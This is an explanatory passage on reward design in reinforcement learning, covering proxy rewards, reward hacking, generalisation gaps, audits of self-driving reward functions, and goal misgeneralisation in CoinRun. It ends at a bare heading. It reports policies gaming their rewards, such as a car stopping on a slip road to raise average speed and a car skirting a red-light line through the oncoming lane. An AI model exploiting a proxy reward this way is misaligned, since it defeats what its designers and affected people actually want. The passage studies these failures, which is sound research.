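# Reward design and generalisation to unseen states in deployed reinforcement learning

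## Rewards, policies and states the policy has never met

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Nobody has to supply the right action for each situation, so the method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write out the steps to reach it. It helped produce AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and companies now use it to rank videos, bid in advertising auctions, match drivers to passengers and train language models.

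Reinforcement learning has two recurring difficulties outside the laboratory. The reward is a formula, and people rarely manage to put everything they want from a system into one. The policy, which is the learned rule of behaviour, can also act unpredictably in situations that training did not contain. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the well-known successes tend to share two favourable conditions: the program could practise at length, on the real system or a faithful simulator, and the task then stayed much the same. Hospitals and motorways are less favourable settings. The paper's example of a success is a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, where crashes did no damage, and then raced with a fixed policy.

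### A thermostat as a decision process

A household thermostat can illustrate the basic terms. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) places a one-dimensional thermostat at the simple end of the range of real systems and a self-driving car at the other. Suppose that every hour the thermostat reads the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature, the time, and whether anybody is home. Those readings make up the *state*. The thermostat then takes an *action*, setting the heating to on or off. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The owner wants to save energy, so the *reward function* gives minus one point for every kilowatt-hour used.

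The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. As Gazi and colleagues explain, this works like a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With hourly steps, a γ of 0.96 gives a horizon of about 25 hours. A γ of 0.75 gives only four hours, so the benefit at breakfast of storing cheap heat at midnight counts for little.

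These pieces form a *Markov decision process*, written (S, A, P, r, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the transition probabilities, r the reward function and γ the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state. Real buildings don't fully meet this assumption. The four readings may be the same on two evenings, but if the walls are warm on one and cold on the other, the house will cool at different speeds. Engineers call such a process partially observable.

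The algorithm does not usually know P. It has to learn from samples which actions lead to high returns, and it searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π; R, D) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here R is the reward function, D is the mix of situations in which the policy runs (weather, seasons, households), and E is the average over random outcomes.

### Two gaps between expected returns

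Owners who want lower bills also want to be warm, and a reward that counts only kilowatt-hours leaves warmth out. What the owner wants, written down or not, is the *true objective*; the reward used in training is a *proxy reward* that stands in for it. Suppose a full accounting would charge one point per kilowatt-hour and five points for each hour that somebody spends at home below 18 °C. With people at home 14 hours a day and no discounting, some invented figures for single days look like this:

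| Controller and day | Energy (kWh) | Cold hours at home | Return counting energy only | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old thermostat, ordinary winter day | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Trained on energy only, ordinary day | 0 | 14 | 0 | −70 |
| Trained on energy and comfort, ordinary day | 15 | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Old thermostat, day at −20 °C | 45 | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| Trained on energy and comfort, day at −20 °C | 30 | 6 | −30 | −60 |

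The controller trained on energy only never switches the heating on. No policy can beat it on the reward it received, and the family freezes. High proxy reward together with a bad result on the true objective is *reward hacking*. To decide what counts as bad, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the result with a "base policy", which may be the controller already in place. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true return below that of the base policy. With π₀ for the old thermostat and R for the true reward, the *reward gap* is

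J(π₀; R, D) − J(π; R, D)

which comes to −20 − (−70), or 50 points a day.

Now give the thermostat the full accounting as its reward. It learns to let the house cool while everybody is out and to start the boiler an hour before they return. On ordinary days it beats the old thermostat by five points. Then comes a day at −20 °C, colder than anything in training. An hour's head start is too short, and the family spends six hours in the cold. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *generalisation gap* as expected return in the training situations minus expected return in the test situations. With D′ for the situations met in use, that is

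J(π; R, D) − J(π; R, D′)

or −15 − (−60), which is 45 points.

Much of that 45-point drop comes from the weather. Any controller scores lower on a day at −20 °C, and the old thermostat's score also falls, from −20 to −45. The learned policy scores 15 points below the old thermostat on the same cold day, and an owner should care about that difference. Kirk and colleagues also caution against judging a policy by the gap alone, since a policy that acts at random is likely to do as badly in training as in testing and so show no gap.

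Either gap can occur without the other. The energy-only controller fails even on the days it trained on, while the controller with the correct reward fails only when the weather goes outside the range it trained on.

A day at −20 °C is an *unseen state* for this policy. *Distribution shift* is broader and covers any difference between how often situations occur in training and in use. If the owner starts working from home, occupied weekday afternoons go from rare to routine, and the policy has to rely on the part of its training with the fewest examples. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy trained with a correct reward stays competent in new states but pursues the wrong goal.

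### How good a proxy has to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that few simplified rewards stay safe however strongly an algorithm optimises them. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (one point to the owner) above cleaning the other two rooms (two points). Roughly, a designer may leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any single detail left in. The energy-only thermostat breaks this rule, since the discomfort it ignores can subtract 70 points while the energy use it counts subtracts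 20.

Their general theorem shows that, if all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this standard is too strict to separate usable proxies from useless ones. Because designers choose a proxy that tracks what they want under familiar behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The optimised policy then visits different states and actions, where the correlation may not hold. They found this pattern in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in language-model training. Keeping the new policy close to the base policy reduced the damage but limited how much the new policy could improve.

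### What a test on familiar states can show

Suppose the owner tests the energy-only controller on last winter's weather, using the training reward as the score. It scores 0 and the old thermostat scores −20, so the new controller appears much better. Checking the proxy against the old thermostat's records would not help either. The two returns differ in states where people get cold, but the old thermostat avoided those states, so the returns agree exactly in both of its rows in the table.

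Scoring a policy with the true reward would expose the reward gap, if somebody could write that reward down. It would still miss the generalisation gap if the policy were tested only in the situations it was trained in, because the gap there is zero. Kirk and colleagues point out that much reinforcement-learning research tested policies this way, on the same game or simulated robot used for training, and that these policies often failed when the environment changed slightly.

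A factory heating network in Darmstadt, Germany, resembles the thermostat example at full scale. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a policy that ran two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. It trained in a simulator that engineers had calibrated against the real plant, to within 6% on electricity and 5% on gas. Over 90 simulated days it earned a total reward of −1,345, against −1,839 for the hand-written rules it was meant to replace. Over three days on the real network it earned −297, against −95 for the rules. Under the rules, the water fell 1.1 °C short of its target temperature in both settings. Under the learned policy, the shortfall was 0.9 °C in simulation and 3.5 °C in reality. Three days with unequal starting conditions are a small sample, but it is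 fairly clear that the policy's advantage in simulation did not carry over to the real network. This *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a training simulator and the real system, is one common source of distribution shift.

The rise in total simulated reward also masked more frequent restarts, which wear out the power units. The units ran for 4.4 hours at a stretch under the learned policy, compared with 15.6 hours under the rules, though the policy still met the manufacturer's three-hour minimum. Lademann and colleagues suspect that the reward weights and the discount factor also put too little emphasis on long-term savings, so the plant may have had both problems.

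For *Physical Atari*, Sutton and Carmack (2026) built a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick. They found that even small differences between learning and deployment could significantly degrade a policy's performance.

### The nine obstacles of 2019

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, then at Google and DeepMind, listed nine obstacles to moving reinforcement learning from research into real use. Most fit easily under reward, unseen states and safety limits, though the researchers did not group them that way.

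| Obstacle | Mainly concerns | On the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed logs of another controller | Unseen states | Logs of a house kept at 20 °C contain no house at 12 °C |
| Few samples from the real system | Unseen states, safety limits | One winter a year, with people living in the house |
| Many continuous readings and actions | Unseen states | Each added sensor multiplies the untried combinations |
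| Safety constraints | Safety limits | Pipes must not freeze |
| Hidden or drifting conditions | Unseen states | The boiler loses efficiency with age |
| Unspecified or conflicting rewards | Reward | Energy against comfort |
| Operators want explanations | None directly | Why did the heating start at 3 a.m.? |
| Decisions in real time | None directly | Easy hourly, hard in milliseconds |
| Delays in sensing, acting or reward | Reward | Rooms warm up long after the boiler starts |

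The paper observes that system owners are often unclear about what they want optimised, and discover further requirements once a policy has begun to optimise the first one. It therefore recommends reporting each component of the reward separately, which is how the wear in Darmstadt was discovered. It also notes that violations of constraints, which are limits stated separately from the reward, are rare in a system's logs. Safety limits are therefore affected by the problem of unseen states, because the logs contain the least data about the situations where a limit matters.

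The extended version, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), reordered the list and turned eight of the nine obstacles into experiments on simulated machines, from a pole balanced on a cart to a walking humanoid. Two of the best algorithms of the day failed quickly when several mild disturbances occurred together.

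Practice has since departed from the list in places. The 2019 paper held that designers should not explicitly rely on a fallback controller that takes over when the policy breaks a limit. The Darmstadt plant had one, and such fallbacks are common in recent deployments.

### Deployment in 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the confirmed deployments, including video recommendation at YouTube, advertising bids at Meta, ride dispatch at DiDi, stock control, video compression, chip layout and the training of language models. The learned part is usually narrow. At DiDi, it estimates the value of having a driver in a given place, and a conventional matching algorithm assigns drivers to rides. Measured gains over an established system are typically one or two percent. Many papers that advertise "real-world" results report only simulations or replays of old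 data, which show far larger gains.

Most policies are not updated once in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that policies should keep learning wherever a reward signal remains available, because the world changes, the policy's own actions change it further, goals change and new situations arise. Their main example is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day and collects the data for its next update in one and a half to two hours. After learning from users' responses, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

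This kind of learning can narrow the generalisation gap. It does not by itself narrow the reward gap, because an accepted suggestion is only a proxy for good code, and a policy that learns faster can also exploit that proxy faster. Kirk and colleagues also object that, in high-stakes uses, auditors can check a fixed policy once but must check a changing policy again after each update.

Behdin and colleagues define deployment as putting a trained policy into its intended environment, where it makes real decisions, a definition that would also cover a two-week trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) uses a finer scale of six levels, from simulation only to commercial product. Four labels are enough for the cases below. A *deployed* policy does its job routinely, and a *field-tested* policy has acted on the real system in a limited trial. A policy *tested only on records* has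 never acted outside the laboratory, and its performance is estimated from data on other decision-makers' choices. *Experimental* work stays in simulators, games or laboratory set-ups.

The controller that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee and language models trained on user approval are deployed. Systems that control cooling in two commercial buildings and manage toothbrushing prompts in a registered clinical trial have been field-tested. Policies that choose drugs for septic shock have been tested only on hospital records. The video game CoinRun is experimental, as are most reward functions written by language models and the published reward functions for self-driving cars.

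## Reward functions written for self-driving cars

Researchers who train driving policies by reinforcement learning usually work in a simulator and write the reward function themselves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited the rewards in 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of these papers in depth and asked the researchers for details the papers left out. A journal version followed in 2023.

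### Why driving resists a single number

Knox and colleagues list eight things that matter about a drive: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. These have no common unit, which makes them hard to weigh against each other. Breaking the law alone can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison.

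Even progress, which looks easy to measure, is hard to reward well. If a car earns points for the share of the route it covers, a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would prefer the second service.

Driving also affects passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, who may weigh speed against safety differently. The right balance may vary between cities.

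Most of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the passenger arrives. The learning algorithm has to work out which of thousands of small steering and braking decisions deserve the credit, so designers are tempted to add intermediate rewards. They also lack an accepted method for judging which of two reward functions is better. Commonly they train a policy, watch it drive, and guess which part of the reward caused anything that looks wrong.

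Knox and colleagues suggest money as a possible common unit. The US Department of Transportation already puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, equivalent to $11.6 million per life in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy on a reward expressed in money.

### Eight checks and their results

The audit's checks apply to the reward itself, whichever algorithm will learn from it. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

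| Check | What a designer should ask | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving as well as for results? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 testable rewards ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does it accept in exchange for finished trips? | None of the 9 demanded driving safer than a drunk teenager's |
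| Loopholes | Does a trained policy have a bad habit that the reward encourages? | Nothing disastrous; one racing car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out a result that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one result twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the policy drove well? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
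| Incomplete description | Could a reader reconstruct the training problem? | Not in 9 of 10 papers |

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards or penalties to guide learning, on top of the reward that measures results. Examples are rewarding a car for staying in the middle of its lane and penalising it for changing lanes. These additions often encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Of the 13 papers with shaping, eight were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied in depth. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using it.

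The preference check compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway through its trip with a car that stays parked. Nearly everybody would choose the parked car. One of the rewards that failed, from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, awarded up to 5 points for every tenth of a second at a good speed and subtracted 10 points for a crash, so about a fifth of a second of driving could make up for a crash. A parked car lost a tenth of a point at every step.

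The two rewards that passed still allowed frequent crashes. One of them, which Isele and colleagues wrote in 2018 for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second, so a car that waited out the 20-second limit lost 1 point. If we ignore the small time penalties on completed crossings, a car that crashed on two of every eleven attempts would score the same on average as the waiting car.

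For comparison, Knox and colleagues calculated a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers by multiplying the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from heavy drinking. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that would still count as acceptable.

The audit covers only the reward formulas and does not predict how a trained car will drive. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The calculations also sum rewards without discounting, whereas nearly all the papers used discounting in training. At a typical γ of 0.99 and ten steps a second, the planning horizon is only about ten seconds, so training never really compared a half-finished trip with a whole one. Still, a researcher could do the preference check on paper in a few minutes,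 and most of these rewards would have failed it.

Knox and colleagues also object to designing rewards by trial and error. A designer who adjusts the reward until one algorithm drives well has fitted it to that algorithm, simulator and length of training. Any later comparison favours the algorithm used for the tuning. They accept the practice when the designer tunes only a separate shaping term, or when watching the policy has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is. Trial and error may also have helped, since designers would probably have noticed and removed any disastrous loopholes.

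### What a crash has to cost

Some invented figures show how the risk check works. A finished 10 km trip scores 100 points, half a trip scores 50 and parking scores 0. A crash costs 100, so a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. Let p be the share of trips that the car finishes, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving and parking score the same when

100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

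which gives p = 1/3. At this *indifference point* the car finishes one trip for every two that it crashes. It covers 10 km on the good trip and 5 km on each of the bad ones, which makes two crashes in 20 km, or one per 10 km. Any safer policy outscores a parked car.

A simpler rule gives the same result. Driving scores the same as parking when the points earned between crashes equal the penalty for a crash. The car earns 10 points per kilometre here, so to require 500,000 km between crashes, the designer has to set the penalty at 10 × 500,000 = 5,000,000 points. If the penalty is below 50 points, even the trip that ends in a crash scores higher than parking, which is the fault the audit found in seven rewards.

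A very large crash penalty can teach a car not to move. Early in training, a policy may crash every kilometre, earning 10 points and losing 5,000,000 each time, while a parked car loses nothing. The algorithm correctly learns that a car driving this badly should stay parked. But a parked car gathers no driving experience, so the policy never improves. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep penalties small.

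Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward describes the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using temporary shaping. With shaping, the designer keeps the true penalty at 5,000,000 and adds a separate term that offsets most of it at first and shrinks to zero as the policy improves, leaving only the true reward. With the figures above, driving scores higher than parking as long as the net penalty is less than ten times the number of kilometres between crashes, so a policy that lasts 1,000 km can learn under a penalty of just under 10,000. Knox and colleagues left it to later work to show that a policy can learn to drive from a reward that passes their checks.

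### Hints that cancel out

Shaping can also be permanent and harmless. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described *potential-based shaping*, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising that state is. For each step from state s to state s′, the policy receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

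Over a run of T steps, each potential along the way enters the discounted sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so that only the two ends remain:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, whether the run ends in an arrival or a crash. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the trip began. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

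Suppose only arrival matters and is worth 100 points, while progress is just a hint. Let the potential be 10 points for each kilometre of the route already driven, with no discounting. A car that drives halfway along a 10-kilometre route collects 50 points in hints. If it crashes there, it moves to a final state with potential zero and loses all 50, so any crash penalty makes the trip score lower than staying parked. Driving in circles to collect progress points, a common loophole in careless shaping, also earns nothing here because each lap returns the car to the same potential.

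The same method fixes the hint about lane position. If a car receives a fixed penalty for every second away from the centre, the total grows for as long as the car takes to pass a cyclist. With a potential-based hint, the car loses points as it moves out and regains them as it moves back.

Potential-based shaping does not determine how large the crash penalty should be. In this example, with a penalty of 100, a policy breaks even if it crashes once for every trip it finishes, or once per 15 km.

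### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In theory, any error in a crash penalty is enough to make optimising it unsafe. Skalse and colleagues proved that two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The theorem holds for any set of stochastic policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that one can nudge some policy's action probabilities slightly in every direction and stay within the set.

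A proxy reward and the true reward rank some policies differently if they have different indifference points, meaning the share of trips a gamble must finish to be worth as much as parking. Suppose the true reward penalises a crash by 5,000,000 points and the proxy by 100. The indifference point is then one trip in three under the proxy and 99.998% of trips under the true reward. A policy that finishes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest scores 85 points under the proxy, well above parking, but about −500,000 under the true reward, far below parking. Such an in-between policy exists whenever the two indifference points differ, however slightly. To rule it out, the two rewards must agree on the indifference point of every policy, in which case they rank all policies alike.

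Skalse and colleagues give this argument for policies that can choose a behaviour at random and stick to it, and they prove a harder version for policies that randomise afresh at each step. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the result, because those sets also contain open sets.

Skalse and colleagues showed that, for a finite list of policies, any true reward has some proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it and still cannot be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem to require that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one straight line. With two policies, for instance, a proxy can only agree with the true reward, reverse it or be constant.

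The theorem does not show how often hacking happens. Some hackable pairs may be harmless because no algorithm would find the policies that the two reward functions rank differently. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that only experiments can show when hacking occurs and how bad it gets.

### A car that stops so that traffic speeds up

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulators of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. In one traffic task, cars from a slip road join a motorway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the learned policy controls a few. The true objective is a short average commute with little acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with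 average speed.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the slip road and never merged, which raised the proxy reward, the average speed of all the cars. In a hypothetical case with ten cars, if merging slows them all to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If nine cars travel at 25 while the tenth stands still, the average rises to 22.5, but the tenth car never reaches its destination. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking under their definition because the true reward falls below that of typical human driving.

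Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. The other four proxies did not lower the true reward. One of these four rewarded an Atari pilot for staying alive and not shooting, and larger networks trained on it also scored better in the real game.

Checking for correlation would not have separated good proxies from bad, because the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred. The exception was the merging task with average speed, where the correlation was negative.

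These results make trial-and-error reward design look riskier. Knox and colleagues suspected that designers choose a reward after short training runs and then train for longer. Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking can also appear with longer training, so a reward that looked sound in the short runs may fail in the final one. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted small network. On the merging task with average speed, three such detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% at telling a problematic policy from an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%.

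### Driving rewards after the audit

Three years after the audit, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same problems. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers left out passenger comfort. Rewarding speed or distance could also reward a car for driving away from its destination, and no industry standard defined safety or comfort in a form usable in a reward function.

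The review recommends a collision penalty that depends on severity, plus a continuous penalty whenever the estimated time to a collision is too short. Knox and colleagues would probably class the second as shaping, since keeping a distance is a way to avoid crashes. If so, it would need one of the safeguards described above.

Knox has since worked on replacing hand-tuned weights. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) start from a short list of measurable features of a run and invent runs by picking a total for each feature. Somebody then compares the invented runs in pairs, and an algorithm looks for weights that give the preferred run the higher score. Obtaining the reward requires no driving or simulation. In tests that included motorway driving, the resulting rewards agreed with a reference reward more closely than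 did rewards that a language model wrote directly. But a formula or a language model made the comparisons, so the tests do not show how well people would make them.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a model trained on images and text to draft driving rewards. Their paper, *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, still describes the usual manual method as trial and error.

### Policies trained by self-play

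The largest recent change in this field is training by *self-play*, in which a policy learns among copies of itself, so the vehicles around it drive better as it improves. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using this method to prepare autonomous trucks for dangerous encounters so rare that a person might drive for years without meeting one.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. One neural network controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world, including cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. It drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days, without training on human driving data. The reward function adds reward for reaching goals, keeping to the centre of the lane and pointing along it, and subtracts reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs,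 and harsh movements.

Gigaflow gives each simulated driver its own random weights on these terms and feeds the weights to the network as inputs. Some drivers become cautious, and others run red lights. After training, an engineer can select a cautious driver by changing the inputs. The engineer still has to choose the weights, but can correct a poor choice without retraining the network.

A single Gigaflow policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. The benchmarks define good driving differently, and reward designers face the same difficulty in defining it. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan ignores red lights and penalises hard braking. On the third benchmark, Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

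In a longer test, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. The comparison favours the policy, because every other road user in the test was a copy of it with safety-first weights. The study was also done in simulation and largely left out the problem of perceiving the road.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. Their reward has these terms, with each weight C drawn at random during training and set to its maximum for testing:

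| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v), with C up to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v), with C up to 1 |
| Crossing the stop line of a red light | −C, with C up to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −C per tenth of a second, with C up to 0.01 |
| Keeping to the lane's centre and direction, and moving forward | Small amounts per tenth of a second |

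The risk check can also be applied to this reward. A full route of eight waypoints earns 2 points, a crash halfway at 10 metres per second leaves a total of 1 − 2 = −1, and parking earns almost nothing. The proportions match the earlier example with the 100-point penalty, so driving breaks even at one crash per route, or about every 40 seconds. The policy drove far better than that, because a car that can finish its route safely earns more by doing so. The risk check therefore shows which drives earn more than staying parked, but not how well a competent policy will drive.

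The red-light penalty in Sisask and colleagues' training reward had a loophole. The CARLA simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. In the other 84%, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which their training reward allowed but CARLA penalises.

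Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although its rule appears to have been very similar, and Sisask and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Gigaflow's network is about ten times larger, so this case does not follow the pattern in which larger networks hack their rewards more. The maps and the amount of training also differed, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

The policy sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns in CARLA, perhaps because its training map had no similar turns. Policies trained without random changes to each car's steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

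The reward contained nothing about giving way. In 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. Sisask and colleagues could add a penalty for passing waiting pedestrians, but they have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has given way at a stop line, so they cannot write that rule into the reward.

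Human driving data offers a way around this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward, which its creators call minimalistic. Their own reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. By the risk check, it breaks even at one crash per finished trip. They first train a small policy τ to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then train the self-play policy π to minimise

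L(π) = L_RL(π) + λ E[ D(τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o)) ]

The first term falls as the policy earns more reward. D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the imitator's, given the same observation o, and λ weights that difference. The imitator thus supplies driving conventions that nobody has written into the reward. *SPACeR* (2025) pursues the same aim with a reward signal from a large model of human driving.

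Cornelisse and colleagues tested the resulting policy on 10,000 nine-second scenes, among recorded human drivers who could not react to it. Scenes with at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, but scenes in which the policy left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The share of scenes it completed without either failure stayed at about 97%.

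## CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

The driving rewards in the last section left something out or gave it the wrong weight. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) showed that a policy can also fail when its reward is correct.

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The character starts at the left-hand end, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the run, and there are no other rewards or penalties. They trained the policy on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The character still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end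 of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation. A policy that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck. To distinguish the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a recorded route would be if the policy were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the policy were following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever lay in front of it. On a simple grid, the method put the probability of goal-seeking at 99.99% for a route that led to the goal's old position and 7% for a route that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

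### How often the policy misses the coin

Many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end, so the policy collects some by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the policy on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It reached the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right. The small difference may just reflect the trained policy's skill at staying alive. In one level, the character kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

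In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. They also made the coin invisible, and the policy's average score hardly changed. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their policy missed the coin less often than one that could not see it, so the policy may have learned a weak tendency to move towards the coin.

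When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the policy missed it much less often at test, and increasing that share reduced misses further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of every level. The resulting policy collected coins anywhere in a level, although no training level had a coin in its first four-fifths. A character that runs straight to the wall will miss some coins spread this way, so even with a modest spread, seeking the coin earns more reward in training than running to the wall.

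This doesn't always work so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained a policy to guide a mouse through mazes with cheese in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then retrained the policy with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner, and it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Why a better reward would not help

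Let R be a reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, D, the two always come together, so

J(π; R, D) = J(π; R′, D) for every policy π

In training, the algorithm receives the same numbers whether the designer meant to reward collecting the coin or reaching the end of the level. The two rewards give different returns only in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

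The designer has to change the levels rather than the reward. Raising the reward for the coin from 10 points to 1,000 would also multiply the score for running to the end by 100. Subtracting points for standing at the wall without the coin would have no effect, because the character never does so in training.

The same ambiguity can arise without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe a program that infers a traveller's preferences from past bookings. The traveller strongly prefers non-stop flights, dislikes flying at night and likes low prices. She took the non-stop flight in two past choices, which fits her real preferences but also fits a preference for non-stop flights, high prices and night departures. A program that infers the second set of preferences will later book an expensive night flight.

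Goal misgeneralisation is in one respect easier to detect than reward hacking, because a policy that hacks its reward still scores well. The CoinRun policy scores badly as soon as the coin moves, so anyone who can still measure the training reward after deployment will notice the drop. Shah and colleagues recommend such monitoring, but point out that someone then has to work out how to retrain the policy.

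### Which goal the policy learns

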